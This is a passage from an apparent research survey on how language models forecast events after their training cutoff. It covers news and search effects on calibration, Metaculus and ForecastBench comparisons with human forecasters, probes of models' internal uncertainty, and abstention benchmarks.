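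Newer models did better on a simpler task. Jhang tested 15 setups, including recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on descriptions of everyday situations. Each description came with a new sentence that people had labeled as making a conclusion more or less likely. For example, wet ground suggests rain, but less strongly if there is a water-splashing festival nearby. In all 15 setups, confidence in the conclusion moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 percentage points. In 13 of them, the change was smaller when the new sentence began with "Someone said that". The dataset gives no correct size for the changes, so this test can't show whether they were too small.

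### When news makes forecasts worse

Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four models 150 forecasting questions from January to July 2025, with and without news from before each question's creation date. The models' average accuracy was 64% without news and 62% with it. With news, it rose from 47% to 59% on finance questions and fell from 63% to 49% on entertainment questions. There were only 25 questions per subject, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

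When asked whether US tariffs on China would rise above 150% by the end of June, a model without news answered "no" with 85% confidence, citing precedent and the obstacles to such a policy. Given headlines from April and May that described an increase to 150% as likely, it answered "yes" with 65% confidence. The increase never happened. The model had treated talk about a policy as if the government were about to enact it.

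In one case, recent headlines about record highs led a model to wrongly predict that the stock market would keep rising. News can also cause a model to misinterpret a question. For a question about applications to an academic program called MATS, the search returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, and the model answered about the trucking show instead.

The paper's calibration scores are less reliable than its accuracy figures. Without news, GPT-4.1 was right on 88% of geopolitical questions but had a Brier score of 0.40. If it gave "yes" a probability above 50% whenever it answered "yes", and below 50% whenever it answered "no", its score could not have exceeded

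$$0.88 \times 0.25 + 0.12 \times 1 = 0.34$$

The likely cause is the mix-up that seems to have affected Nel's KalshiBench, between confidence in "yes" and confidence in the answer.

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, found a more general tendency to raise forecasts after reading news. They tested small models on 500 questions, of which only 15% resolved "yes". News raised Qwen2.5-7B's average forecast from 33% to 49%, making it more overconfident about "yes", and its ECE rose from 0.183 to 0.343. News only slightly improved its ranking of events that happened above events that didn't, with AUROC rising from 0.71 to 0.72.

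The amount of coverage seems to be part of the problem. Newspapers write about events that might happen, so several articles about a possible event are weaker evidence for it than they may appear. Even five deliberately balanced articles per question raised the average forecast by 3 to 7 percentage points, depending on the setup. Taking the median of Qwen2.5-7B's separate forecasts from each article improved its Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222, which was still worse than the 0.159 it got with no news. Fabricated articles also had the same effect whether their labels named a major news agency or an obscure website.

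More capable models usually benefit from searching. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models on 150 Kalshi questions at five points between each market's opening and closing. Search improved every model's overall score, with the largest gains just before the market closed. This may be because news reports had made the outcome much clearer by then, although a date filter can also let through pages published later.

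But search made seven of the ten models worse on political questions. GPT-5.2's Brier score on these questions almost matched the market price's without search, but was 48% higher (worse) than the market's with it. The size of this effect is uncertain because there were only 30 political questions and Lee and colleagues don't give error ranges.

### Reacting too little and accepting too much

Models can accept almost any passage that states a fact yet change their forecasts too little after reading the news. If a passage names a new health secretary, the model can repeat the name, but to update a forecast it has to work out how strong the evidence in a headline is.

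Suppose a merger has a 30% chance of going ahead, and a newspaper reports that the two companies' lawyers have met. If such a report is twice as likely when a merger will go ahead as when it won't, the probability should rise to 46%. If it is five times as likely, the probability should rise to 68%. The article doesn't give this ratio, so a model could correctly treat the news as favorable and still raise its forecast by the wrong amount.

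The tests also score different things. FutureBench counts a planted answer as accepted whether the model's confidence in it is 51% or 99%, while EvolveCast measures how much the model's confidence changes. The same model could therefore appear to accept new information too easily on one test and adjust too little on the other, even if it treats evidence the same way in both.

Another possibility, suggested by Lu and Zhang's results, is that models respond more to the amount of news coverage than to its content. Their models were about the same size as the larger ones in EvolveCast, but they raised their forecasts substantially after reading several articles and hardly improved at telling which events would happen. If the amount of coverage matters more, a model might react too little to a single decisive report and too much to a dozen speculative ones. Researchers could test this by giving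 one model both kinds of news about the same question.

### Does retrieval raise confidence more than accuracy?

Retrieval makes models more accurate on many factual questions, so some rise in confidence is justified. Results so far are mixed on whether confidence rises more than it should.

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with and without search. It measured the model's average confidence on questions the model got wrong in every setup.

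| Questions | Setup | Accuracy | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (general knowledge) | No search | 15.5% | 87.9% |
| Natural Questions (general knowledge) | Trained to search | 43.1% | 94.8% |
| HotpotQA (facts from several pages) | No search | 18.7% | 85.9% |
| HotpotQA (facts from several pages) | Trained to search | 27.4% | 96.7% |

Searching made the model more confident in its wrong answers. Running code had the opposite effect on mathematics problems. On one set of competition questions, confidence in wrong answers fell from 97% to 87%. Xuan and colleagues suggest that code gives clear feedback, while search results are noisy. A failed program may produce an error message, but a page about the right subject can look helpful even if it doesn't contain the answer.

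Assuming the model was about as confident in its right answers as in its wrong ones, its overall overconfidence on Natural Questions fell from roughly 72 points to 52 with search, because accuracy rose much more than confidence. On HotpotQA, it stayed at almost 70 points. But search made confidence less useful as a warning, since the model was now nearly certain even when it was wrong.

Other studies also report worse calibration with search. In *BrowseComp-ZH* (2025), a set of difficult questions about the Chinese web, DeepSeek-R1's calibration error rose from 59% to 65% with search. In Kale's test of models on 783 older facts, search raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 52% to 85% but raised its ECE from 0.10 to 0.27.

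Kale attributes the higher ECE to overconfidence, which can explain only part of it. With search, only 15% of GPT-5-mini's answers were wrong, so overconfidence could have added at most 0.15 to its ECE, even if the model had been completely certain of every answer. The rest must come from correct answers given with too little confidence or from a calculation error. The paper's accuracy tables also contradict each other for the two larger models. Its results are therefore weak evidence about whether search makes confidence too high or too low.

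Xuan and colleagues and Kale both compare confidence on questions about established facts. Kale reports accuracy but not confidence for the 288 questions whose answers had changed since training, where retrieval matters most. Lower confidence isn't always the right goal on such questions. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), models that received news and market prices often gave less extreme forecasts than the market for events that later happened. But this comparison leaves out events that didn't happen, so it can't show whether the models were too cautious.

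Training can reduce the overconfidence that comes with searching. Xuan and colleagues rewarded models both for answering correctly and for giving confidence that matched their accuracy. This cut expected calibration error (ECE) by up to 68% compared with ordinary search training, while accuracy stayed similar. The models were trained with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and the improvement carried over to searches of the live web.

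## What do forecasting tournaments with AI entrants show?

In a live forecasting tournament, entrants give probabilities before anyone knows the outcome, which rules out leakage and makes these tournaments the cleanest test of forecasts about events after a training cutoff. Backtests have produced less reliable claims. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), Metaculus' review of 11 of its own analyses and about 80 outside sources, describes a system that narrowly beat the human crowd on 177 past questions, with a Brier score of 0.0934 against 0.0952. The system won only after a statistical correction that the crowd's forecasts didn't get, and an informal attempt to repeat the result on other questions failed.

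Tournaments have a different limitation because they mostly test whole systems. A typical entrant searches the web, runs one or more models several times and combines the answers. Some tournaments also give it estimates from traders or other forecasters. A good score shows that the whole system works, but the model inside it could still be badly calibrated when it answers from memory.

### How Metaculus compares bots with professionals

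Metaculus runs FutureEval, a series of tournaments for AI programs ("bots") that submit forecasts automatically. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, 173 bots took part in the spring 2026 round. The round had 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten "Pros", whom Metaculus selects for their forecasting record on its site, answered a random third of them.

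The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other. Bots forecast during the last 90 minutes of that period and couldn't see the Pros' answers. Metaculus combined the ten Pros into one team, taking the median of their forecasts on yes-or-no questions, and did the same for ten bots. It chose the bots by their results on the other two thirds of the questions, so lucky guesses on the questions used to compare the teams couldn't affect which bots were chosen.

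The head-to-head score for each yes-or-no question is

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \ln\left(\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{Pros}}}\right)$$

where each *p* is the probability that a team gave to what actually happened. Zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the Pros did better. Suppose the bots give an event a 60% chance and the Pros give it 75%. If it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60/0.75) ≈ −22. If it doesn't, they score 100 × ln(0.40/0.25) ≈ +47, because they gave "no" a higher probability.

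Logarithmic scoring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the bots assign a 1% probability to an event that happens and the Pros assign 10%, the bots lose 230 points. Over 99 questions, that one miss lowers their average by 2.3 points.

### The record so far

The table gives the bot team's average score in each comparison with the Pros. The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

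| Round | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.6 to 6.1 |

The bots lost every round, but their last two losses are small enough to be due to chance. For summer 2026, Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935, which means that two equally good teams would differ by at least this much about 93.5% of the time. The summer interval in the table is estimated from this p-value. The summer average is closer to zero than the spring average, but its interval is wider, and either team could really be about 6 points better.

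The bot team's improvement since 2025 is much clearer than the difference between the last two rounds. On yes-or-no questions, the team scored −14.8 in Q2 2025 and −2.51 in spring 2026. This means it typically gave the actual outcome about 14% less probability, in relative terms, than the Pros did in Q2 2025, and 2.5% less in spring 2026.

Individual bots were further behind the Pros than teams of bots were. In the spring round, nine of the ten Pros outscored every bot, though only four did in the summer. On its own, the best spring bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding many weaker bots lowered the team's score, and in the summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The near-tie depends on combining a few strong systems. The Pros use language models too, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

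Bots and people compete individually in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with about fifty questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot from the company Preseen came third in spring 2026. On August 20, bots were first, fourth and fifth in the summer Cup. De Neufville works with Preseen, but had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

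Simpler bots do less well. One that Metaculus built around Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd among the 54 forecasters who answered more than three quarters of the questions in the spring Cup. It also came 33rd in the full field of 1,130, but most people answer only some of the questions.

### Many small losses and a few large wins

The Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the spring questions. If the teams had been equally likely to win each question, there would have been less than a 1% chance of a split this uneven. But many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the averages were close, and the Pros' lead in average score wasn't statistically significant.

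One possible explanation is that the Pros were more confident. Suppose the Pros give an event 95% and the bots give it 90%. The bots lose 5 points if it happens and gain 69 if it doesn't. If the true chance is about 93%, the two teams come out almost even on average, although the Pros win 93% of the questions. A more cautious bot team would lose most questions by a small margin and win a few by a large one, as happened in the spring.

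Numeric questions may also be responsible, since the bots outscored the Pros on them by an average of 3.47 points. We would need the individual forecasts to tell which explanation is right, because a cautious team and a confident one can have the same average score.

### Calibration and the causes of error

Metaculus tested calibration more directly by applying Platt scaling to bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025. This method fits a curve that converts a bot's stated probabilities into ones that better match how often events happened. It would not improve perfectly calibrated forecasts, but according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, it improved the bots' Brier scores by an average of 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice ones.

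If the curve removed all of the miscalibration on yes-or-no questions, a gain of 0.016 means that the bots' probabilities typically differed from how often events happened by about √0.016 ≈ 13 percentage points. That is similar to the 11 to 15 points for Claude Opus on Polymarket questions, even though most of these bots could search for news. The gain alone doesn't show whether the bots were overconfident or underconfident, and they may have changed a lot since early 2025.

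Some of the bots' mistakes suggest overconfidence. Bot makers reported that their programs sometimes treated an open question as settled and submitted a near-certain forecast. One maker lost 80 points on a single question because of a units error. Such errors can make a bot certain for reasons unrelated to the event. A person would probably notice that a forecast was a thousand times too high, but an automated system may submit it.

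Many successful bot makers cap their bots' probabilities, for example at 97%, to limit the damage from confident errors. Among the prize winners in fall 2025, those who used caps tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.48. This is weak evidence that caps help, because the survey covered many features of the bots and some would correlate with success by chance. In the spring survey, none of 33 features had a significant effect after Metaculus corrected for the number of tests. A cap lowers confidence on every question where the bot is very sure, so it doesn't require the bot to recognize which situations are unfamiliar.

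FutureEval also offers a better test of reasoning than Nel's comparison of different models, because Metaculus ran the same eight models at both standard and higher reasoning settings, with the same instructions. The higher setting scored better in all eight pairs. GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 with more reasoning and 4.6 with less, relative to Metaculus' other bots. Because logarithmic scores penalize confident errors heavily, this is evidence against the idea that longer reasoning generally makes forecasters much more overconfident. It doesn't rule out a small increase in overconfidence that better accuracy outweighs.

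These bots have instructions to put extra weight on the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This is good advice for an ordinary set of questions, and 67% of the yes-or-no questions in the spring round resolved "no". But during a bank run or a coup, it could make a forecaster too slow to react.

### The claim of parity on ForecastBench

ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters on a larger set of questions. Each round has 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from records such as share prices and economic statistics, and half are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

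In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI (p = 0.41) and from xAI and Google DeepMind (p between 0.14 and 0.16) were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system divides a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models, so its result doesn't measure any one model's confidence.

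A high p-value means only that the test didn't detect a difference. The institute acknowledges that the uncertainty ranges overlap substantially and that the results are more consistent with parity than with a win for AI. It also warns that the rankings may shift as more questions resolve.

By May, AI systems had matched superforecasters on dataset questions. By July, superforecasters ranked below 17 submissions on a preliminary leaderboard that uses only those questions. New systems typically appear there about ten days after they submit their forecasts, so their early rankings mostly measure skill at predicting the very near future. A model can rank well at that stage if it has good data on last week's share prices, even if it has little understanding of what might be different next year.

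Cassi's system was also the first from a named developer to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute considers this significant because such questions "often require judgment about novel, one-off events". If they do, the result would be some evidence that AI systems can handle novelty. Critics dispute both the comparison with people and the institute's description of the questions.

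### A human baseline from 2024

The superforecasters in the comparison made their forecasts in July 2024, and the institute hasn't published newer ones with the July results. AI systems have answered different questions since then. ForecastBench adjusts scores for question difficulty, but the institute says this extrapolation grows less reliable over time.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that the superforecaster baseline was weak even in 2024. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, says that those in the baseline worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, and that discussion and updating are normally essential to their method. ForecastBench uses the median of their forecasts, which gives them some of the benefit of a team, but taking a median doesn't let them share facts that only one of them knows.

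In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, some superforecasters also objected that AI developers get several attempts. With hundreds of entries, the best score probably includes some luck.

FutureEval avoids several of these problems. The Pros and bots answered the same questions in the same period, the Pros could talk to each other, and Metaculus chose the bot team based on other questions. The bots still came close to the Pros in both 2026 rounds. Good Judgment's article appeared before Metaculus published those results and cited earlier ones, in which the Pros led by a large margin. The outdated baseline is a good reason to doubt ForecastBench's exact ranking, but FutureEval supports the broader claim that the best AI systems are close to expert forecasters on ordinary questions.

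The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, which would give a more direct answer. Good Judgment expects the new round to become outdated in the same way unless superforecasters take part continuously.

### Copying the market price

For each market question, ForecastBench shows entrants the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. If a contract that pays a dollar when an event happens is priced at 36 cents, the event has roughly a 36% chance according to the market. An entrant could get a respectable score by copying that number without knowing anything about the subject.

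In *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analyst calculated what copying would earn. ForecastBench adjusts each Brier score for difficulty and converts it to an index:

$$\text{Brier Index} = 100 \times \left(1 - \sqrt{\text{adjusted Brier score}}\right)$$

Higher is better on this scale. The table gives scores on market questions in August 2026.

| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
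| Always answering 50% | about 50 |
| ForecastBench's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's baseline models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

The baseline models are general-purpose language models that the institute runs itself. Without the market price, they scored little better than they would have by answering 50% to every question. Seeing the price improved their scores greatly, but they adjusted it, and on average their forecasts were worse than the price itself.

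Copying market prices can't explain Cassi's lead over the superforecasters. Both scored well above the copying line, and the superforecasters had seen the prices too, including one who wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. But the prices gave both a strong starting point, so their scores don't show how well either would forecast subjects that no market covers.

Dominus also reports that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the price, and that none demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. This comparison uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, but entrants saw a price that was ten days older and, on average, less accurate. An entry that exactly copied the older price would therefore tend to do worse than the newer one. 75% of the 273 systems on the leaderboard did no better than the price entrants saw.

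Cassi's system and the superforecasters each beat even the newer price in separate tests, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. These results are reasonable to take seriously because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis. If Dominus had picked the two winners from the 527 entries afterwards, luck would be a bigger concern.

A close match with the market price doesn't prove that a system copied it. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. But half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%. Two independent forecasters who know an outcome is almost certain will give nearly the same number.

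A drop in the published index between months can also be mistaken for a decline in skill. The superforecasters' score fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they hadn't made any new forecasts. The index depends on the difficulty of all the questions in the pool, and the pool had become harder.

### What does the model itself contribute?

An accuracy score can't separate a forecaster's own information from information already in the market price. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) tries to isolate the forecaster's contribution. The researchers first predicted outcomes from prices alone, then added a model's forecasts and measured how much the predictions improved. A model that only repeats the price should produce no improvement.

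A study of 370,972 forecasts from 25 ForecastBench rounds between July 2024 and May 2026 found that adding a language model's forecasts improved the log-likelihood by about 0.001 on average. That is equivalent to assigning about 0.1% more probability, in relative terms, to what happened. The improvement didn't grow with newer models. Adding superforecasters' forecasts improved the log-likelihood by about 0.09, or roughly 9% more probability.

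The human figure is much less certain because it comes from 23 people and 56 market questions in a single round. The result for models applies mainly to the institute's own baseline runs, so it doesn't contradict the success of Cassi's system. Systems from outside developers that did their own research added slightly more information than the baseline models, though Vaticinus Research, which develops forecasting systems, calls this evidence fragile.

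This method measures information rather than calibration. A model that gives 99% to every event with a true chance of 70%, and 1% to every event with a true chance of 30%, is badly overconfident but can still help predict outcomes, because the calculation can adjust its 99% to 70% and its 1% to 30%. So the finding that bare models add almost no information doesn't show whether their confidence is well calibrated.

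The baseline models' index of 51.5 without prices doesn't settle this either, because ignorance and overconfidence can both produce a poor Brier score.

A live test of a system called AIA Forecaster gives a clearer hint. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the system had a Brier score of 0.10 on 64 live markets, and that removing search in live testing made its score 3.6 times worse. If both figures refer to the same markets, its score without search was about 0.36. Answering 50% on every market would have scored 0.25, so at least 0.11 of the score would have come from misplaced confidence or bad luck. With only 64 markets, luck could explain some of that excess.

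In FutureEval, the benefit of search was less certain. A bot using DeepSeek-R1 scored higher with a news service than with no research, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped. The questions came with background information, which may have made searching less important. Both tests suggest that search helps, but the size of the benefit probably depends on how much information the model is already given.

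### How new are the questions?

A one-of-a-kind event can still be easy to predict. Every election is a new event, but a candidate with a 40-point lead in the polls will almost certainly win. Good Judgment objects that some of ForecastBench's market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, could just as well be dataset questions. A forecaster can get most of the information needed for that question from temperatures in past years and in the first weeks of the month.

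The Forecasting Research Institute's view has some support, since market questions also cover politics and other subjects where no single data series gives the answer. But when half of the prices are already close to certainty, much of the average score comes from questions that require little judgment. A system can also do well on a truly new event by relying on the market price, if traders noticed that the situation was unusual.

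Tournaments also favor subjects that have already attracted attention. After a relevance shift, a forecasting site will probably add questions about the newly important subject only once it is in the news, when a bot with search can find plenty of articles about it. The first day, before anyone has written those questions, is a harder test of a model's memory.

A sudden event can affect a routine forecasting question. FutureEval asked about the average US gasoline price in April 2026, which was $4.10 a gallon. This question tested how much probability each entrant had left for surprises if an oil shock came after the forecasts, but mostly tested whether entrants had read the news if the shock came before. An average over all questions doesn't distinguish these cases.

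Good Judgment argues that superforecasters have an advantage in such moments because they don't always follow the market. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, traders bet heavily against further interest rate rises, while superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts and were right. According to Good Judgment, a *Financial Times* test on rate decisions found that an AI system did as well as the market but relied heavily on market-based figures. This evidence makes the argument plausible, but one successful example from a company that sells forecasts can't show how often resisting the market improves a forecast.

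### Splitting the results

The best way to check for hidden failures is to score different kinds of questions separately, as Metaculus does by question type. In spring 2026, the bot team scored −2.51 on yes-or-no questions, −5.02 on multiple-choice questions and +3.47 on numeric questions. A year earlier, it had lost on all three types, by between 14.8 and 32.9 points. The spring comparison included only nine multiple-choice and 27 numeric questions, so the ranking of the three types may not last.

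The numeric result also leaves out some of the worst possible forecasts, because Metaculus' software rejects any that put almost no probability within the question's expected range. Bots sometimes submitted such forecasts. A system that predicted millions of cases of a disease when the range ended at 10,000 might get an error message instead of a terrible score. The website also stops people from making such forecasts, so the rule treats both sides equally, but FutureEval can't rule out the extreme upper estimates that Merrill and colleagues found.

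The spring analysis doesn't divide the questions by forecast horizon or by how surprising the outcomes were, and it doesn't include a calibration curve. All its questions resolved between January and May 2026, so even a split by horizon would cover only a few months.

For ForecastBench, Dominus grouped questions by how far the market price was from 50%. Compared with the market, the average entrant did best when the price was near 50% and worst when it was near 0% or 100%. Grouping by price is fairer than grouping by how surprising the outcomes were, because everyone could know the price beforehand.

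But a question can be uncertain without being especially new, such as a close election between two familiar parties, and traders can be very confident about a situation they have misunderstood. A forecaster that follows the market would do worst in the second case, and the available samples contain few chances to observe it. The superforecaster sample has only 57 resolved market questions. If nearly half of those had prices within 5 points of certainty, and the prices were well calibrated, at most one or two of these near-certain questions would have gone against the market.

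A single event of that kind could change the ranking. Suppose one forecaster gives it a 3% chance and another 20%. If the event happens, their Brier scores on that question are 0.94 and 0.64. Averaged over 57 questions, the difference is about 0.005, roughly the same as the gap between Cassi's system and the superforecasters on market questions.

AI systems' success on ordinary questions may not fully carry over to other kinds. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year ago on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, and found that they did significantly worse. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions.

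The institute also planned to add quantile questions to ForecastBench in fall 2026, which could reveal large errors that its yes-or-no questions miss.

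## Can a model detect that a situation is new, and adjust its confidence?

Capping a bot's probabilities lowers its near-certain forecasts on both familiar and new questions. To lower confidence specifically on new questions, a system needs a signal that a question is new and a rule for how much to reduce the probability. A model may contain that signal internally even when its answer shows no doubt.

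### Reading the model's internal state

As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these numbers without changing the model. To build a probe for correctness, they ask the model thousands of questions, save its activations and mark each answer right or wrong. In the simplest case, the probe multiplies each activation *x<sub>i</sub>* by a weight *w<sub>i</sub>*, adds a constant *b* and converts the total into a probability:

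$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

Training adjusts the probe's weights until these probabilities fit the marks. The probe can then estimate the chance that the model's answer to a later question is right, without asking the model for its confidence. This requires access to the model's activations, which most outside researchers don't have for commercial models.

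*No Answer Needed* tested probes that read only the question and predicted whether the model would answer it correctly. They predicted this better than the model's stated confidence did, and probes trained on one set of factual questions also worked on another. The signal was strongest in Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model in the study. When models replied "I don't know", the probes usually gave low scores too.

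The same probes did much worse on questions that require mathematical reasoning. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* found that probes can predict success in mathematics and programming, but it trained them on those tasks. A probe therefore seems to need training examples that resemble the questions it will be used on, and in a new situation there may be none. Predicting whether an answer will be correct is also different from detecting that a question is new, since a question's difficulty doesn't depend only on its novelty.

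### Familiar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a more specific sign in two of Google's Gemma 2 models and in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked each model for facts about thousands of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

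One feature was active almost exclusively on known names and another on unknown ones. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, "Michael Jordan" and the film title "12 Angry Men" activate the "known" feature, while the altered versions "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men" activate the "unknown" one.

The researchers also changed the features directly. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made Gemma 2 2B decline nearly every question about unknown names, and even a question about a famous player. Removing that feature made refusals much rarer. The model normally declined to answer when asked about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but it made up an answer when the researchers strengthened the "known" feature. Overall, though, strengthening that feature reduced Gemma 2 2B's refusals only slightly and didn't reduce Llama 3.1 8B's.

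These experiments suggest how a familiar name can keep a model from saying "I don't know". If a model tends to decline when the "unknown" feature is active, it may confidently answer a question about a famous singer's new record label, because the singer's name is familiar even though the fact is new. This is a plausible guess, since Ferrando and colleagues didn't test new facts about known names.

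In a test of 283 songs released after the models' training cutoffs, the "unknown" feature was active on 53% of the titles in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B. The "known" feature was active on 6%, 22% and 13%, respectively. In the Gemma models, the "unknown" feature was therefore inactive for nearly half of the new songs, possibly in part because song titles often reuse common phrases. Some titles may also have appeared in the training data before the songs came out.

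An outdated fact would be harder still to detect this way. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling knowledge, rather than whether its answer is true. A model still recalls a safety limit that regulators have since replaced, so its activations may look the same as they did when the answer was right.

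### How far do probes beat stated confidence?

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test on forecasts. It mainly studies EF-8B, a small model that the company Eternis trained to forecast. The questions are open-ended, such as which stadium will host a football match, and most come with five news articles.

EF-8B gave its answers about 50% confidence on average but got only about 37% right. Its stated confidence also did not reflect how unstable its answers were. When the researchers raised the setting that controls randomness, the share of repeated answers that matched the most common one fell from 66% to 30%, but average confidence stayed near 50%.

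The researchers trained probes on EF-8B and on two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air. The table compares these probes with the models' stated confidence.

| Model and questions | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EF-8B, main test | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| EF-8B, sports news | 0.089 | 0.064 | not given | not given |
| EF-8B, Al Jazeera news | 0.178 | 0.140 | 0.59 | not given |
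| GLM-4.7-Flash, main test | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, main test | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

For EF-8B, the probe had half the calibration error of the model's stated confidence but was no better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Its advantage may therefore come entirely from its training on tens of thousands of marked answers, since the stated confidence was not corrected. When EF-8B stated 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated 75%, it was right 44% of the time. A table converting 93% to 70% and 75% to 44% would have removed much of the error without using the model's internals.

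Sarfati and colleagues conclude that overconfidence comes more from how models report their confidence than from a lack of knowledge about their own accuracy. Their GLM results support this better than their EF-8B results, because the GLM probes also ranked answers better. Part of that advantage could have come from reasoning text that already contained the final answer or a probability. After the researchers removed those cases, the AUROC of GLM-4.5-Air's probe was still 0.110 higher (95% interval 0.069 to 0.149). For GLM-4.7-Flash, the difference was 0.055 and could be due to chance.

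The Al Jazeera questions come closest to a test of novelty, because they date from late 2025 and early 2026 and come from a different source than EF-8B's training questions. On them, the model's stated confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. The probe was still better calibrated than the stated confidence, but its error was three times as large as on the main test. Some of the questions also lacked news articles, so we can't tell whether the date, the source or the missing articles caused the worse results.

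A probe would not offer much protection against false news either. In a separate experiment, the researchers added one misleading article to each of 489 prompts, and in 81% of cases EF-8B adopted the article's claims and openly cited it. Across these cases and others in which the researchers removed a real article, the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the model's forecast 84% of the time. If a convincing false report makes the model more confident, the probe's estimate will probably rise too.

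### The spread of possible answers

Another sign of missing knowledge is how many different answers a model considers plausible. Sarfati and colleagues made a larger version of the forecaster, EF-32B, answer immediately without reasoning, and took its eight most probable answers. They measured the spread of the probabilities *p<sub>i</sub>* with entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

*H* is zero when one answer has all the probability and about 2.1 when eight answers share it equally. The researchers divided 302 questions into thirds by *H*.

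| Spread of answers | Right when answering immediately | Right after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 54% | 56% |
| Middle | 35% | 39% |
| High | 9% | 13% |

A wide spread was a good warning that the model didn't know the answer. The prompt contained the right answer for 5% of the high-spread questions, compared with 16% of the low-spread ones. Reasoning for longer barely helped with the high-spread questions, so the researchers suggest searching for more evidence instead, though they didn't test this.

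Reasoning also did little to change the model's confidence. Across questions in the main test, EF-32B's stated confidence after reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.90 with its stated confidence when it had to answer at once.

A narrow spread is less informative, because 44% of the low-spread answers were wrong even after reasoning. A model that learned an old rule and has never seen the new one may have only one candidate answer. It would then show no spread, even though its answer is out of date.

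### Declining to answer

A model can also respond to a sign of missing knowledge by declining to answer. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, including over 35,000 questions that a model should either decline to answer or answer with qualifications. Some have no known answer, such as which country will host the 2050 Olympics. Others contain a false premise or leave out necessary details. To test outdated information, the researchers compared the October and December 2024 versions of a question set and counted a question as unanswerable if its answer had changed.

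Models did fairly well on the questions that matter most for a training cutoff. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, appropriately declined to answer or qualified its answer on 95% of questions about outdated information (74% in a smaller sample) and 79% of questions with unknown answers, but only 53% of questions with false premises.

The wording may have made the outdated questions easier to recognize. One published example asks for the "current audience score" of the "most recent season" of a television series, and Qwen 2.5 32B replied that its information ended in September 2023. A question about a safety limit, such as the one for lead in workers' blood, need not include words like "current" or "most recent".

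More capable models weren't reliably better at declining. On the questions whose answers had changed, models with higher accuracy tended to decline less often. The larger Llama models did about as well as the 8B version across all the datasets. Training models to reason made them considerably worse, as the comparison of each model with the one it was built from shows:

| Model | Average accuracy | Unanswerable questions declined |
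|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
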